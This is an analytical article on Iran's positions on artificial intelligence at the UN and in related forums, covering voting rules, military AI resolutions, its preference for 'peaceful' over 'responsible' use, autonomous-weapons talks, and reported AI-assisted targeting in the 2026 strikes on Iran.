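# Iran's positions on artificial intelligence at the United Nations and in other international forums

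## Where Iran speaks on AI, and the older disputes behind its arguments

Iran's government takes positions on artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations and in several related bodies. Most of its statements concern military uses of AI, and others concern who should write the rules for civilian systems. Iranian diplomats argue that states should use AI only for peaceful purposes and that a few advanced countries must not monopolise it. They also prefer a binding treaty to voluntary principles. Iran has no leading AI developer and faces heavy American sanctions, so access to foreign technology is also a practical concern.

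Iranian delegates made much the same case about nuclear material, chemicals and computer networks years before they made it about AI, often in the same forums and sometimes in nearly the same words.

### The forums and their rules

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on AI bind no state, but they show what most governments are willing to support, and the Assembly can use them to assign work to UN staff. For example, the UN's disarmament office held a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 because the Assembly had proposed one in a resolution (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

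The General Assembly does its detailed work in committees on which every member state sits. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second with economic questions, including AI as a tool of development. A committee votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on the drafts it approves, usually in December. The same text can therefore have two slightly different vote counts, a few weeks apart.

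A draft passes in committee if more states vote for it than against it. In the full Assembly, Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", including recommendations on peace and security. Abstentions count on neither side, so a draft can pass even when the states that oppose it or abstain outnumber its supporters. On 25 November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

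Many texts never come to a vote because no delegation objects, but any member can request one. At a single meeting in November 2023, the First Committee approved a text on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, without a vote, and voted on a separate draft about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action (United Nations, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023). Russia's delegate complained that the sponsors of that draft were undermining what states had built under the CCW.

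The Security Council has fifteen members and can bind every state and impose sanctions. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. Iran is not a member and speaks there by invitation. On 24 September 2025, South Korea, which held the presidency, chaired an open debate in which governments from outside the Council could speak, recorded in the United Nations' transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Such debates create no obligations. Iran has more at stake in the Council over its nuclear programme than over AI. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the most recent case, in which China and Russia vetoed a US-backed sanctions panel.

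In Geneva, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. Their Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so any one party can block a text. A protocol to the CCW would bind the states that joined it, so the Geneva talks could in principle create stronger legal obligations than the Assembly can. In practice, the states that object determine how fast the talks move. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that when the talks closed in November 2026, opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

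Iran still defends consensus. Rahimi Majd (2025), a second counsellor at Iran's New York mission, told the First Committee on 28 October 2025 that the disarmament bodies were paralysed because some nuclear-armed states and their allies lacked political will, not because of the procedural rules. In an Assembly vote Iran is one state in 193, but under consensus a state with few allies can block a text as easily as a great power can. The United States and Israel can block texts too, however, which makes consensus the slowest way to get the binding treaties Iran also wants.

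Some specialised bodies also deal with AI. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. UNESCO recommendations are not binding and need only a simple majority, while its conventions need two thirds. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, seek consensus first but can fall back on a two-thirds vote. AI matters there because a chemist can use the same software to look for a medicine or a poison.

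### How to read a vote

A government votes yes when it can accept a text, even if it dislikes parts of it, and no when it rejects the text or the project behind it. Abstentions are harder to interpret because the delegate may have had no instructions, or the government may object but not want to be seen voting against a popular cause. Iran often states an objection when it abstains. In *Explanation of Vote On Draft Resolution* (2021), Iran's mission to the UN said that it had abstained on a nuclear verification text because the approach was "selective and limited".

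Delegations can also ask for a separate vote on one paragraph. These votes often show the main disagreement, which a country's vote on the whole resolution can hide. A resolution's preambular paragraphs give the background, and its operative paragraphs contain the Assembly's requests and decisions. In November 2025 India voted for a resolution on military AI as a whole but abstained on one paragraph of each kind. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from India's mission to the UN, says India abstained because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and does not accept obligations from human rights law there.

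The final tally can mislead even more, because countries can vote the same way for different reasons. Russia and the United States both voted against that resolution. In the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the draft a vehicle for an exclusively Western approach. The American delegation feared it would be a first step towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

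The explanation of vote, a short speech that goes into the meeting's record, is the best evidence of a state's reasons because the delegate has to tie the objection to specific words in a draft, in front of people who have spent weeks negotiating it. It is still a public justification, and a government may have motives it doesn't disclose.

### Who speaks for Iran

Iran's mission in New York makes most of the country's statements. Amir Saeid Iravani, the permanent representative, addressed the Second Committee in October 2025; by November 2026 Gholamhossein Darzi was speaking as ambassador, as Press TV's *Iran warns against weaponization of AI* (2026) shows. In the First Committee the speaker is often a more junior diplomat such as Rahimi Majd, but an explanation of vote commits the government equally whether a counsellor or an ambassador reads it out. Iran's mission in Geneva covers the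 disarmament bodies there. Dehghani (2026), its deputy head, spoke for Iran in August 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiates treaties.

Presidents speak for Iran at the UN General Assembly's opening debate each September, and ministers speak for it at specialised conferences. Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of 'invisible dictatorship'* (2026) is tagged with "GFEAI 2026" and the title of Iran's science minister. The abbreviation apparently refers to UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its reports are good evidence of the message the government wants to send abroad, but of little else.

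Iran also speaks through two groups it belongs to. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has some 120 mostly developing member states, issues joint statements on disarmament, and developing countries negotiate on economic matters through the Group of 77 and China. An Iranian delegate usually begins by aligning Iran with the group's statement and then adds national points. Rahimi Majd (2025) did so in the First Committee on 15 October 2025, after Uganda spoke for the Movement. Iravani (2025), in *Ambassador's Statement at 2nd Committee*, did the same after Iraq spoke for the Group of 77.

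Iran's alignment with group statements shows what wording it will accept, but not where it differs from the many other governments that accept the same wording. When the General Assembly adopted the military AI resolution in December 2025, 167 of its 193 members voted yes, and most of the Non-Aligned Movement must have been among them. Iran was one of only five states to abstain, according to the United Nations. Iran explains its reasons in its national statements.

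### The right to peaceful technology

The oldest argument in those statements comes from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article IV, parties have an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they follow the treaty's rules against the spread of weapons. They also have a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for those purposes. The treaties against chemical and biological weapons contain similar promises. States without these weapons agreed not to acquire them, partly in return for access to the civilian technology.

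Iran complains that the countries holding the technology have not kept their side of the bargain. Suppliers coordinate export controls through small groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear goods and the Australia Group for chemical and biological ones, and Iran regards the resulting refusals to export as political. Rahimi Majd repeated the charge on 15 October 2025, condemning the "misuse of export control regimes" and sanctions that hold back developing countries. In the same speech, Rahimi Majd described Iran as the largest victim of chemical weapons in modern history, a reference to Iraq's attacks during the war of the 1980s. Iran can thus present itself as a country that has suffered chemical attacks and is still refused chemical technology for permitted uses.

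On 1 November 2021 an Iranian delegate extended this argument to technology in general. In *EoV on Draft Resolution on Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2021), Iran's mission to the UN strongly supported a First Committee resolution, proposed by China, on international cooperation in "peaceful uses". The delegate called it a "globally accepted norm" that all countries may join in the "greatest possible exchange of equipment, materials, science, and technology" for peaceful purposes. This wording is very nearly that of Article IV, with "nuclear" removed and "all countries" replacing the treaty's parties. The delegate also argued that small groups of countries restrict exports on security grounds, some of which are exaggerated or completely false, and that these restrictions widen the divide between developed and developing states. The delegate's prime example was American sanctions.

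Most of Iran's later position on AI repeats what the delegate said about science and technology. In a November 2025 speech about military AI, Iran's delegate claimed an "inalienable right" of all states to develop and use emerging technologies.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States reject the argument that the treaties create a general right to technology. France's delegate, speaking for all three at the same 2025 meeting but about a different draft, said that none of the three treaties entitles a state to obtain technologies from other states. That reading seems to me hard to fault, because a duty to facilitate exchange does not oblige a state to hand over any particular item, and Article IV comes with conditions. Whether Iran has met those conditions is also disputed. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its inspection obligations in June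 2025, the day before Israel attacked. Still, the treaties do promise exchange, and Iran is far from alone in thinking that suppliers have honoured that promise grudgingly. Iran's argument has a more basic problem when applied to AI, because states have never struck a bargain over AI like the nuclear one, and Iran therefore has no AI treaty to support its language of treaty rights.

### The quarrel over law in cyberspace

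The second statement of 1 November 2021 concerned information technology. Since 1998 the First Committee had passed resolutions on the security of computer networks, and from 2004 groups of government experts wrote reports on it. These groups had a limited number of seats and were separate from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, despite sharing its name. In 2013 the experts concluded that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do online. In 2018 the Assembly set up a rival forum, an open-ended working group open to every member state. The two ran side by side for a few years.

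The draft before the Committee in 2021 referred to both the working group and the expert groups. *EoV on Draft Resolution on ICTs in the context of international security* (2021), a statement by Iran's mission to the UN, first recalls Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and that Iran blames on the United States and Israel. It then sides with the working group as the more inclusive body and says that the group had no need to rely on the experts' "disputed conclusions". Iran joined the consensus but stated for the record that it did not agree with the references to the expert groups and their reports. The Committee's result counts this as full agreement, so the reservation appears only in Iran's explanation.

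The speech did not specify which conclusions Iran disputed. Iran made the link to law explicit four years later, in its 2025 speech on military AI. Its delegate said it would be premature to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to AI, and pointed to cyberspace, where states still disagreed about the law after 25 years of talks in the working group. The group was much younger than that, but the figure fits the whole period the UN had been discussing the subject. Cuba's delegate made a similar argument that morning, warning against forcing the idea that international law applies to cyberspace and asking for new binding standards.

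The word "fully" matters in the Iranian sentence because Iran accepts that international law applies in cyberspace to some extent. In 2020 the general staff of its armed forces published its own account of how it applies. Iran objects to a small group of experts, or a majority, declaring the question settled before states have negotiated anything new. But leaving it unclear how far existing law covers cyber operations makes it harder for Iran, itself a target, to call an operation illegal. In 2021 Iran's delegate called the attacks on its infrastructure "malicious" and "irresponsible", but did not call them unlawful.

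The written views that Iran sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025 repeat its earlier themes almost unchanged, from peaceful use to double standards, but the objection to the word "responsible" is new. Neither speech of 1 November 2021 contains a similar objection, and Iran's delegate did not object to the phrase "responsible state behavior" in the title of the 2021 draft.

### Iran's main statements and votes on AI

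Votes on autonomous weapons are left aside here.

- **August 2024:** Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei speaks in Tehran about AI and foreign control over it.
- **November 2024:** Iran abstains in the First Committee on the first military AI draft, which passes by 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations.
- **2025:** Iran sends the Secretary-General its written views on military AI.
- **6 November 2025:** Iran tells the First Committee that it will oppose some paragraphs of the second military AI draft and abstain on the whole.
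- **December 2025:** Iran abstains when the General Assembly adopts that text by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions.
- **September 2026:** Iran warns that AI could bring about an "invisible dictatorship", as Press TV reports on 16 September.
- **November 2026:** Darzi says that technology must serve exclusively peaceful purposes, as Press TV reports on 25 November.

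## Military AI: why Iran wants "peaceful" and not "responsible" use

The Netherlands and South Korea drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, 79/239, which passed on 24 December 2024. The Assembly encouraged governments to address the technology's opportunities and its risks, such as arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those uses make up most of what armies do with AI, from sorting intelligence and planning supply routes to suggesting targets.

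Iran abstained when the First Committee voted separately on the request for views, and then it sent its views anyway.

### Iran's six points

Iran's first argument is that the power to regulate must stay a "sovereign prerogative" of states because non-state actors, presumably AI companies above all, have a leading role in the field. Its remarks on computer security on 6 November 2025 suggest what that means in practice. Iran's delegate welcomed a rule, recorded in the United Nations transcript, that lets outside organisations into the UN's new forum on the subject only as consultants, and only if no government objects. The military AI draft of the same day offered academics, campaigners and companies "full participation" in talks in Geneva. Iran abstained on that paragraph without explaining why, but this broader access may be part of the reason.

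Iran's second point is that states should use AI, like the technologies of cyberspace and outer space, exclusively for peaceful purposes. It qualifies this by saying that armed forces can also "peacefully benefit" from AI "under proper circumstances". Iran does not describe those circumstances or give an example.

Third, Iran wants the UN to set the rules by consensus. It argues that only this procedure includes everyone and protects each state's sovereignty, and that it would prevent an AI gap between rich and poor countries. A central role for the UN would also hold back what Iran calls "exclusivist national approaches".

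Fourth, Iran doubts that existing law fully applies to AI, a doubt its delegate repeated in November 2025. It argues that governments still understand the technology too poorly to be sure. The doubt covers human rights law as well as humanitarian law, which among other things forbids attacks on civilians. Iran says the legal framework "might need adaptation". Fifth, it therefore prefers legally binding arrangements between states to norms or political declarations.

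Finally, Iran objects to the term "responsible application". It considers the term too abstract for a field that requires precision, and fears that the wording would "open the door to a politicized approach". It asks the UN to use "peaceful application" instead in any future instrument.

### How Iran voted

Iran had acted on the last point before putting it in writing. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) records that three countries, Iran, Russia and Israel, asked for votes on the 2024 draft. The Committee voted separately on thirteen paragraphs. Only Iran and Russia opposed the four on responsible use, and Iran abstained on the other nine.

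A year later the sponsors submitted a second draft, L.46, which mainly added the proposal for the Geneva exchange of June 2026. Before the vote on 6 November 2025, Iran's delegate called responsible application an "ambiguous notion" with a "selective and restrictive tendency" and said Iran would vote against the four paragraphs that contained it. The delegate also asked for a "comprehensive and inclusive study" before anyone decides whether the law needs further development.

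The table gives Iran's votes in the First Committee, taken from the UN report on the 2024 session and the UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

| Part of the draft | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four paragraphs on responsible use | Against, with Russia alone | Against, with Russia and, on two of them, the United States |
| Paragraphs on existing law | Abstained | Abstained |
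| Follow-up work | Abstained on the request for views | Abstained on the Geneva exchanges |
| Whole draft | Abstained; passed by 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions | Abstained; passed by 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions |

The full Assembly adopted the second draft on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58, and Iran abstained, as it had on the first in 2024. The UN General Assembly's voting record for 2024 shows that the United States and Israel voted for the first resolution. Both voted against the second, along with Russia, North Korea and Burundi, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

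Iran presents its objection as a defence of states that the technological powers leave out, but most of those states don't share it. China, India, Pakistan and Iraq voted for all four "responsible" paragraphs in both years. The 2024 text also linked a promise of voluntary help for developing countries to "responsible" AI in the military domain. To be consistent, Iran apparently had to vote against the kind of assistance it asks for elsewhere.

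### The sponsors and their critics

The Dutch and South Korean case starts from the fact that some governments already have policies on military AI while others are still working out what they think. The Dutch delegate therefore proposed moving "step by step" and said that the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint". South Korea's delegate gave a more definite aim, to agree on principles for responsible use. Sixty-three states had joined as co-sponsors by the day of the vote.

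This approach has several advantages. Armies are adopting the technology now, while a treaty would take years to negotiate, and many governments could not yet say what they would want in one. Exchanging views commits no government to anything, and UN staff put the cost of the Geneva exchanges at about $78,000. It is also hard to see how Iran could object to them in principle, since it says that understanding is limited and that an inclusive study must come first, and three days of talks open to every state are at least a start on that study. Iran neither supported the exchanges nor voted against them.

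Russia did vote against them, arguing that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. Its main complaint, that the draft promotes an exclusively Western approach, has a specific basis in the text. The paragraphs on responsible use require AI to be "human centered, reliable and trustworthy", and Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law contains no such criteria and that states have not agreed on them. The draft also gives credit to summits on responsible military AI held outside the UN, the first two of which the sponsors hosted in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. A government can reasonably suspect that it is being asked to endorse conclusions that others reached without it.

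Iran's complaint about politicised language is close to Russia's, but the two countries want nearly opposite things. Russia's delegate also accused the sponsors of exaggerating the dangers, and argued that AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors. That argument is hard to reconcile with Iran's call for exclusively peaceful AI.

Belarus's delegate objected that the key concepts had no clear definitions and that the text mixed areas that need different rules, such as conventional and chemical weapons. Belarus wanted to leave the subject to existing bodies, including the expert group on autonomous weapons. Mexico criticized the wording more strongly, with an argument close to Iran's. Its delegate said the sponsors kept using "responsible" although member states had never agreed on what it meant, and seemed to have settled the meaning in advance. Mexico also pointed to the imbalance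 between countries whose armed forces already use AI and those whose forces do not. It still voted for the resolution because it wanted the First Committee to deal with the subject, but it abstained on some paragraphs to register its doubts.

India also voted in favour, and its reservation about human rights law has a serious argument behind it. Humanitarian law lets a soldier kill an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, while human rights law normally allows lethal force only as a last resort. A targeting system built to meet one standard might therefore fail the other. The usual reply is that human rights law still applies in wartime and that humanitarian law, as the more specific set of rules, helps to interpret it. India's doubt is much narrower than Iran's, because India accepts that humanitarian law governs military AI, while Iran questions whether even that law applies in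 full.

### The AI resolution Iran supported

Iran has voted for one UN text on military AI, a resolution Mexico proposed in autumn 2025 on AI in nuclear command and control systems. In it, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Iran supported the draft in the First Committee, where it passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

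On 3 November, Iran's delegate explained the vote in the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate praised the demand for "meaningful human control over nuclear decision-making", said states must never hand such decisions to autonomous systems, and added that reducing nuclear risks cannot replace disarmament.

France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the draft, while China and India abstained. India's delegate said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve command systems and that the draft relied on concepts without a common meaning. The Netherlands and South Korea, which champion responsible military AI, also abstained in committee. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons is surely part of responsible use, so Iran could fairly say that the sponsors of the idea applied it selectively here.

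The vote was easy for Iran, however, because the demand applies to states with nuclear weapons, and Iran says that it neither has nor wants them. The vote also shows that Iran can accept imprecise language. Governments have argued for years over what makes human control "meaningful", but Iran's delegate used the phrase without asking for a definition.

### Is "peaceful" any clearer than "responsible"?

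Iran is right that "responsible" is vague, as Mexico and Belarus also noticed, and "trustworthy" does little to clarify it. But the meaning of "peaceful" is also disputed. States have argued since the 1960s about whether the peaceful use of outer space excludes all military activity or only aggression. Iran's submission can be read either way, because it calls for exclusively peaceful use and then lets armed forces benefit.

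An air-defence crew might use a program to rank incoming missiles by the danger they pose. If "peaceful" means non-military, the crew must stop using the program. If it means non-aggressive, the crew can keep using it, but so can any army that describes its operations as defensive, as nearly all do. Iran offers no test for distinguishing these cases.

The word "peaceful" works better in nuclear law, from which Iran takes much of its language, because inspectors can weigh uranium, check how far a plant has enriched it and compare the results with a country's declarations. Software is much harder to verify, since the same model can plan deliveries for a hospital or an artillery unit, and copying it leaves no physical material to measure. "Responsible" at least covers practices that someone could check, such as testing a system before using it and having a trained officer approve each target.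 Iran's preferred term looks less precise than the one it would replace.

A better argument for "peaceful" than precision is that it calls the purpose itself into question, while "responsible" describes how an army uses AI and assumes that it may. New Zealand's delegate made a similar point about nuclear weapons on 3 November 2025, criticising the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" in a Japanese resolution because it implies that responsible nuclear rhetoric exists. Anyone who thinks armies should not use AI to select targets at all has good reason to resist a phrase that assumes they will. But armies already do, and none of the major military powers has offered to stop. Rules about how they use it could protect some people in the meantime.

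Iran's conduct suggests that it objects less to the word "responsible" than to who wrote it. On the same day that it voted against "responsible application", Iran joined the consensus on the new UN forum for computer security, whose full title includes "advancing responsible State behaviour". Its delegate criticised the balance of the report but, as in 2021, did not object to the title. States, including Iran, had negotiated that forum by consensus, whereas the sponsors of a resolution wrote the AI language and a majority approved it. This difference makes Iran's position more coherent than its complaint about abstraction does, and easier to answer, because governments could agree on a meaning in open talks of the kind that the sponsors proposed.

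### Does existing law apply?

The UN General Assembly affirmed in the first preambular paragraph of resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. The phrase is almost circular, probably deliberately. A government that accepts it agrees that an unlawful attack stays unlawful when software helps to plan it, but not that the law already answers every question AI raises, such as who is to blame when a commander relies on a faulty recommendation. Iran therefore rejects a stronger claim than the one the Assembly made, which may be why it abstained on the paragraph instead of voting against it.

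How much the doubt matters depends on what Iran means by it. If Iran only means that the law has gaps, few governments would disagree, and Iran could say so while affirming the law that exists. Egypt more or less did this in 2025, when its delegate insisted that international law applies fully to every military use of AI and still asked for stronger language on human control. But Iran may mean that how far existing law applies remains undecided until states have studied the matter and agreed. An army using a new tool could then claim, during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty, that nobody has settled which rules bind it.

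That claim would be weak in court. Humanitarian law regulates what armies do, whatever equipment they use. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that this law covers all kinds of weapons, including future ones. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, and Iran cannot suspend them by expressing a reservation in a speech. The damage is more likely to be political, as it is with Iran's similar doubts about cyberspace. On 6 November 2025, Iran's delegate called the American and Israeli attacks of that June unlawful and accused the United States of complicity in violations of humanitarian law, a few minutes before questioning how far that law applies to AI. Iran has needed existing law even more since the strikes of 2026, in which AI reportedly helped to choose targets, but an attacker's lawyer could cite Iran's own doubts against it.

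Iran has a tactical reason to hold back from saying that existing law applies to military AI. Governments that oppose a new treaty often say existing law is enough, and a state that agrees too readily may undermine its own case for negotiating one. But a state can say both that the law applies and that it is insufficient, so Iran is giving up a useful argument now to keep leverage in negotiations that may never begin.

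### Can a treaty come out of consensus?

Consensus can produce a binding treaty like the one Iran wants, but slowly. The Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and nearly every country has since joined. The negotiations took more than a decade and succeeded only after the Cold War ended.

The UN's long talks on computer security are a recent and less encouraging precedent. Iran's delegate told the First Committee that they had left an imbalance, with too much attention to voluntary norms and too little to binding obligations. Those talks ran by consensus, the procedure Iran recommends for AI. The American position is a more immediate obstacle. In November 2025 the American delegate said the United States would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called such efforts a violation of national sovereignty.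 Iran also appeals to sovereignty, but argues from it that the UN should be in charge. While the American policy lasts, a treaty that needs American consent has practically no chance.

One argument for requiring consensus is that a treaty without the leading military powers would restrain only less powerful countries. A treaty on AI-assisted targeting that the United States, China and Russia all ignored would do little for Iran's security. But Iran does not apply this reasoning consistently. It votes for the annual resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a treaty that states adopted by majority vote in 2017 and that no nuclear-armed state has joined. On 3 November 2025, Iran's delegate said the treaty's adoption and entry into force marked important progress.

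In March 2013 Iran joined North Korea and Syria in using the consensus rule to stop a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. If states ever agree on binding rules for military AI, they may well have to take the same route. Iran would then have to choose between the treaty it says it wants and its insistence on consensus.

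## Autonomous weapons and the AI-aided strikes on Iran in 2026

States have come closer to a treaty on autonomous weapons than on any other military use of AI. Iran says it wants binding rules for military AI, but it abstained on 1 November 2023, when the First Committee approved the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

### Iran's four reasons for abstaining

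Iran's delegate, Ghourbanpour, explained the vote in the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). The first reason was that the draft did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons. The second was that it brought human rights, which Iran supports in principle, into a disarmament text, where Iran thinks they do not belong. The third was that it mentioned an event that had deliberately excluded some member states, and regional meetings that Iran considered out of place in a global document. The delegate also said that the CCW's expert group should concentrate on the treaty's own members and not extend its reach.

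The complaint about definitions has some substance, because a government that does not know which of its weapons a text covers has a fair reason to hesitate. When the Secretary-General collected governments' views the following year, many noted that no agreed definition existed, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Several wanted to leave out certain air and missile defences, which have fired automatically at incoming threats for decades and whose software follows fixed rules. Governments disagreed about whether a weapon had to use AI in choosing targets to count. Several also argued that "lethal" describes how someone uses a weapon and has no basis in humanitarian law.

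But the main practical step in the 2023 resolution, which banned nothing, was to ask governments for their views. This gave Iran a chance to propose a definition. No state voted against the request, but Iran and 15 others abstained. Iran was also not among the governments whose replies reached the UN by the May 2024 deadline. It abstained on a similar request about military AI too, but it answered that one.

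Iran's objection to human rights language is hard to reconcile with its own speeches. In 2023 its delegate said the objection applied to all First Committee documents. On 24 October 2025, however, Rahimi Majd told the same committee that supplying arms to Israel constituted "grave violations of international human rights and humanitarian law". Iran evidently considers human rights law relevant to conventional weapons when accusing Israel, though it may object only when the Committee itself adopts such language.

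The delegate did not name the event that had excluded some states. It may have been the 2023 summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, to which the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. Iran's objection was mild. It abstained on the paragraphs on human rights and outside events, which Russia, Belarus, Mali and North Korea voted against, and on at least eight others. A year later it was much firmer and voted against every paragraph on "responsible" military AI.

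China, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also abstained on the whole text. Iraq, Egypt, Pakistan and Cuba voted for it.

The Assembly has returned to the subject every year. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, the same number as in 2023, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In it, the Assembly calls on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The coalition published the totals but not how each state voted, so they don't show whether Iran abstained again.

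### Outside the CCW

Iran's fourth reason makes more sense given that Iran is not among the CCW's 128 parties. A state outside the treaty can attend meetings as an observer and may get to speak, but the parties can reach consensus without it. Iran therefore cannot block a text in Geneva, as Russia or Israel can, and does not get the protection it sees in consensus.

In 2023 Iran in effect refused to let a body it had not joined make rules for everyone. This position is legally sound, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. But it leaves open where Iran does want governments to write the rules, since Iran also did not support the involvement of the General Assembly, where it has a vote.

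Iran could join the CCW by accepting at least two of its protocols, and would then have the same power Russia has to block texts. It has given no public sign of wanting to join. The protocols restrict landmines and incendiary weapons, among other things, and Iran is wary of limits on conventional arms. In 2023 it abstained on resolutions supporting the treaties that ban cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines.

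### Russia, the treaty's supporters and the Non-Aligned Movement

Russia's delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that international law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no updating. Russia opposed a treaty and a moratorium, and argued that these weapons can do some tasks better than human operators and with fewer errors. It called the CCW expert group the only proper forum. The United States voted for the resolution but said it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument. It had proposed draft articles with six allies to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies.

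Most supporters of a treaty want a "two-tier" agreement, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's working text, according to Stop Killer Robots.

| | Existing law | A treaty on autonomous weapons | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | Applies fully and needs no change | Opposed | The CCW expert group only |
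| **United States (2023)** | Applies, but states should clarify how | Too early | The CCW expert group |
| **Treaty supporters** | Applies, but is not enough | In favour | The CCW, with pressure from the Assembly |
| **Iran** | Too early to say that it fully applies to AI | Wants binding rules on military AI, but abstained in 2023 | The UN, by consensus |

The Non-Aligned Movement's joint position is closer than Iran's vote to the position of the treaty's supporters. In 2018, Venezuela submitted a paper to the expert group on behalf of the Movement and other CCW members, calling for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. However, joint positions do not bind the Movement's members. Belarus, India, Mali and Niger, all members, cast four of the five votes against the 2023 resolution.

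### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set that year as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In a video message, he asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that nearly 100 countries backed talks on a binding ban.

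According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European Union diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Some of the treaty's supporters softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

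Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The members will "elaborate" an instrument under humanitarian law, and the expert group will report back in 2028. The decision neither mentions nor rules out a binding instrument. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, presented it as an agreement to start drafting, according to The Brussels Times, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" in an Associated Press report on ABC News. The campaigners' description seems closer to the truth to me, because by agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument, the members committed to working on one but not to finishing it.

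Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, although the talks continued informally. Iran could have attended only as an observer, so the same objection could have excluded it. In 2023 Iran had asked the expert group to concentrate on the treaty's members, but a group that did so strictly would exclude Iran. If the members eventually agree on a binding protocol, Iran will have to join the CCW before it can join the protocol. If they settle for guidelines, these will be the kind of voluntary norms that Iran considers inadequate.

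### AI in the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two days before the expert group met in Geneva. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI in the campaign, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране* (2026). *Irán acusa a EE.UU. ante la ONU de usar IA* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports that Cooper said the tools process huge amounts of data and turn hours or days of analysis into seconds, but that people make the final decision on what to strike and when.

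One of the systems was Maven, a platform made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines images and other intelligence, picks out possible targets and helps officers assign weapons to them. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). At the time, it reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

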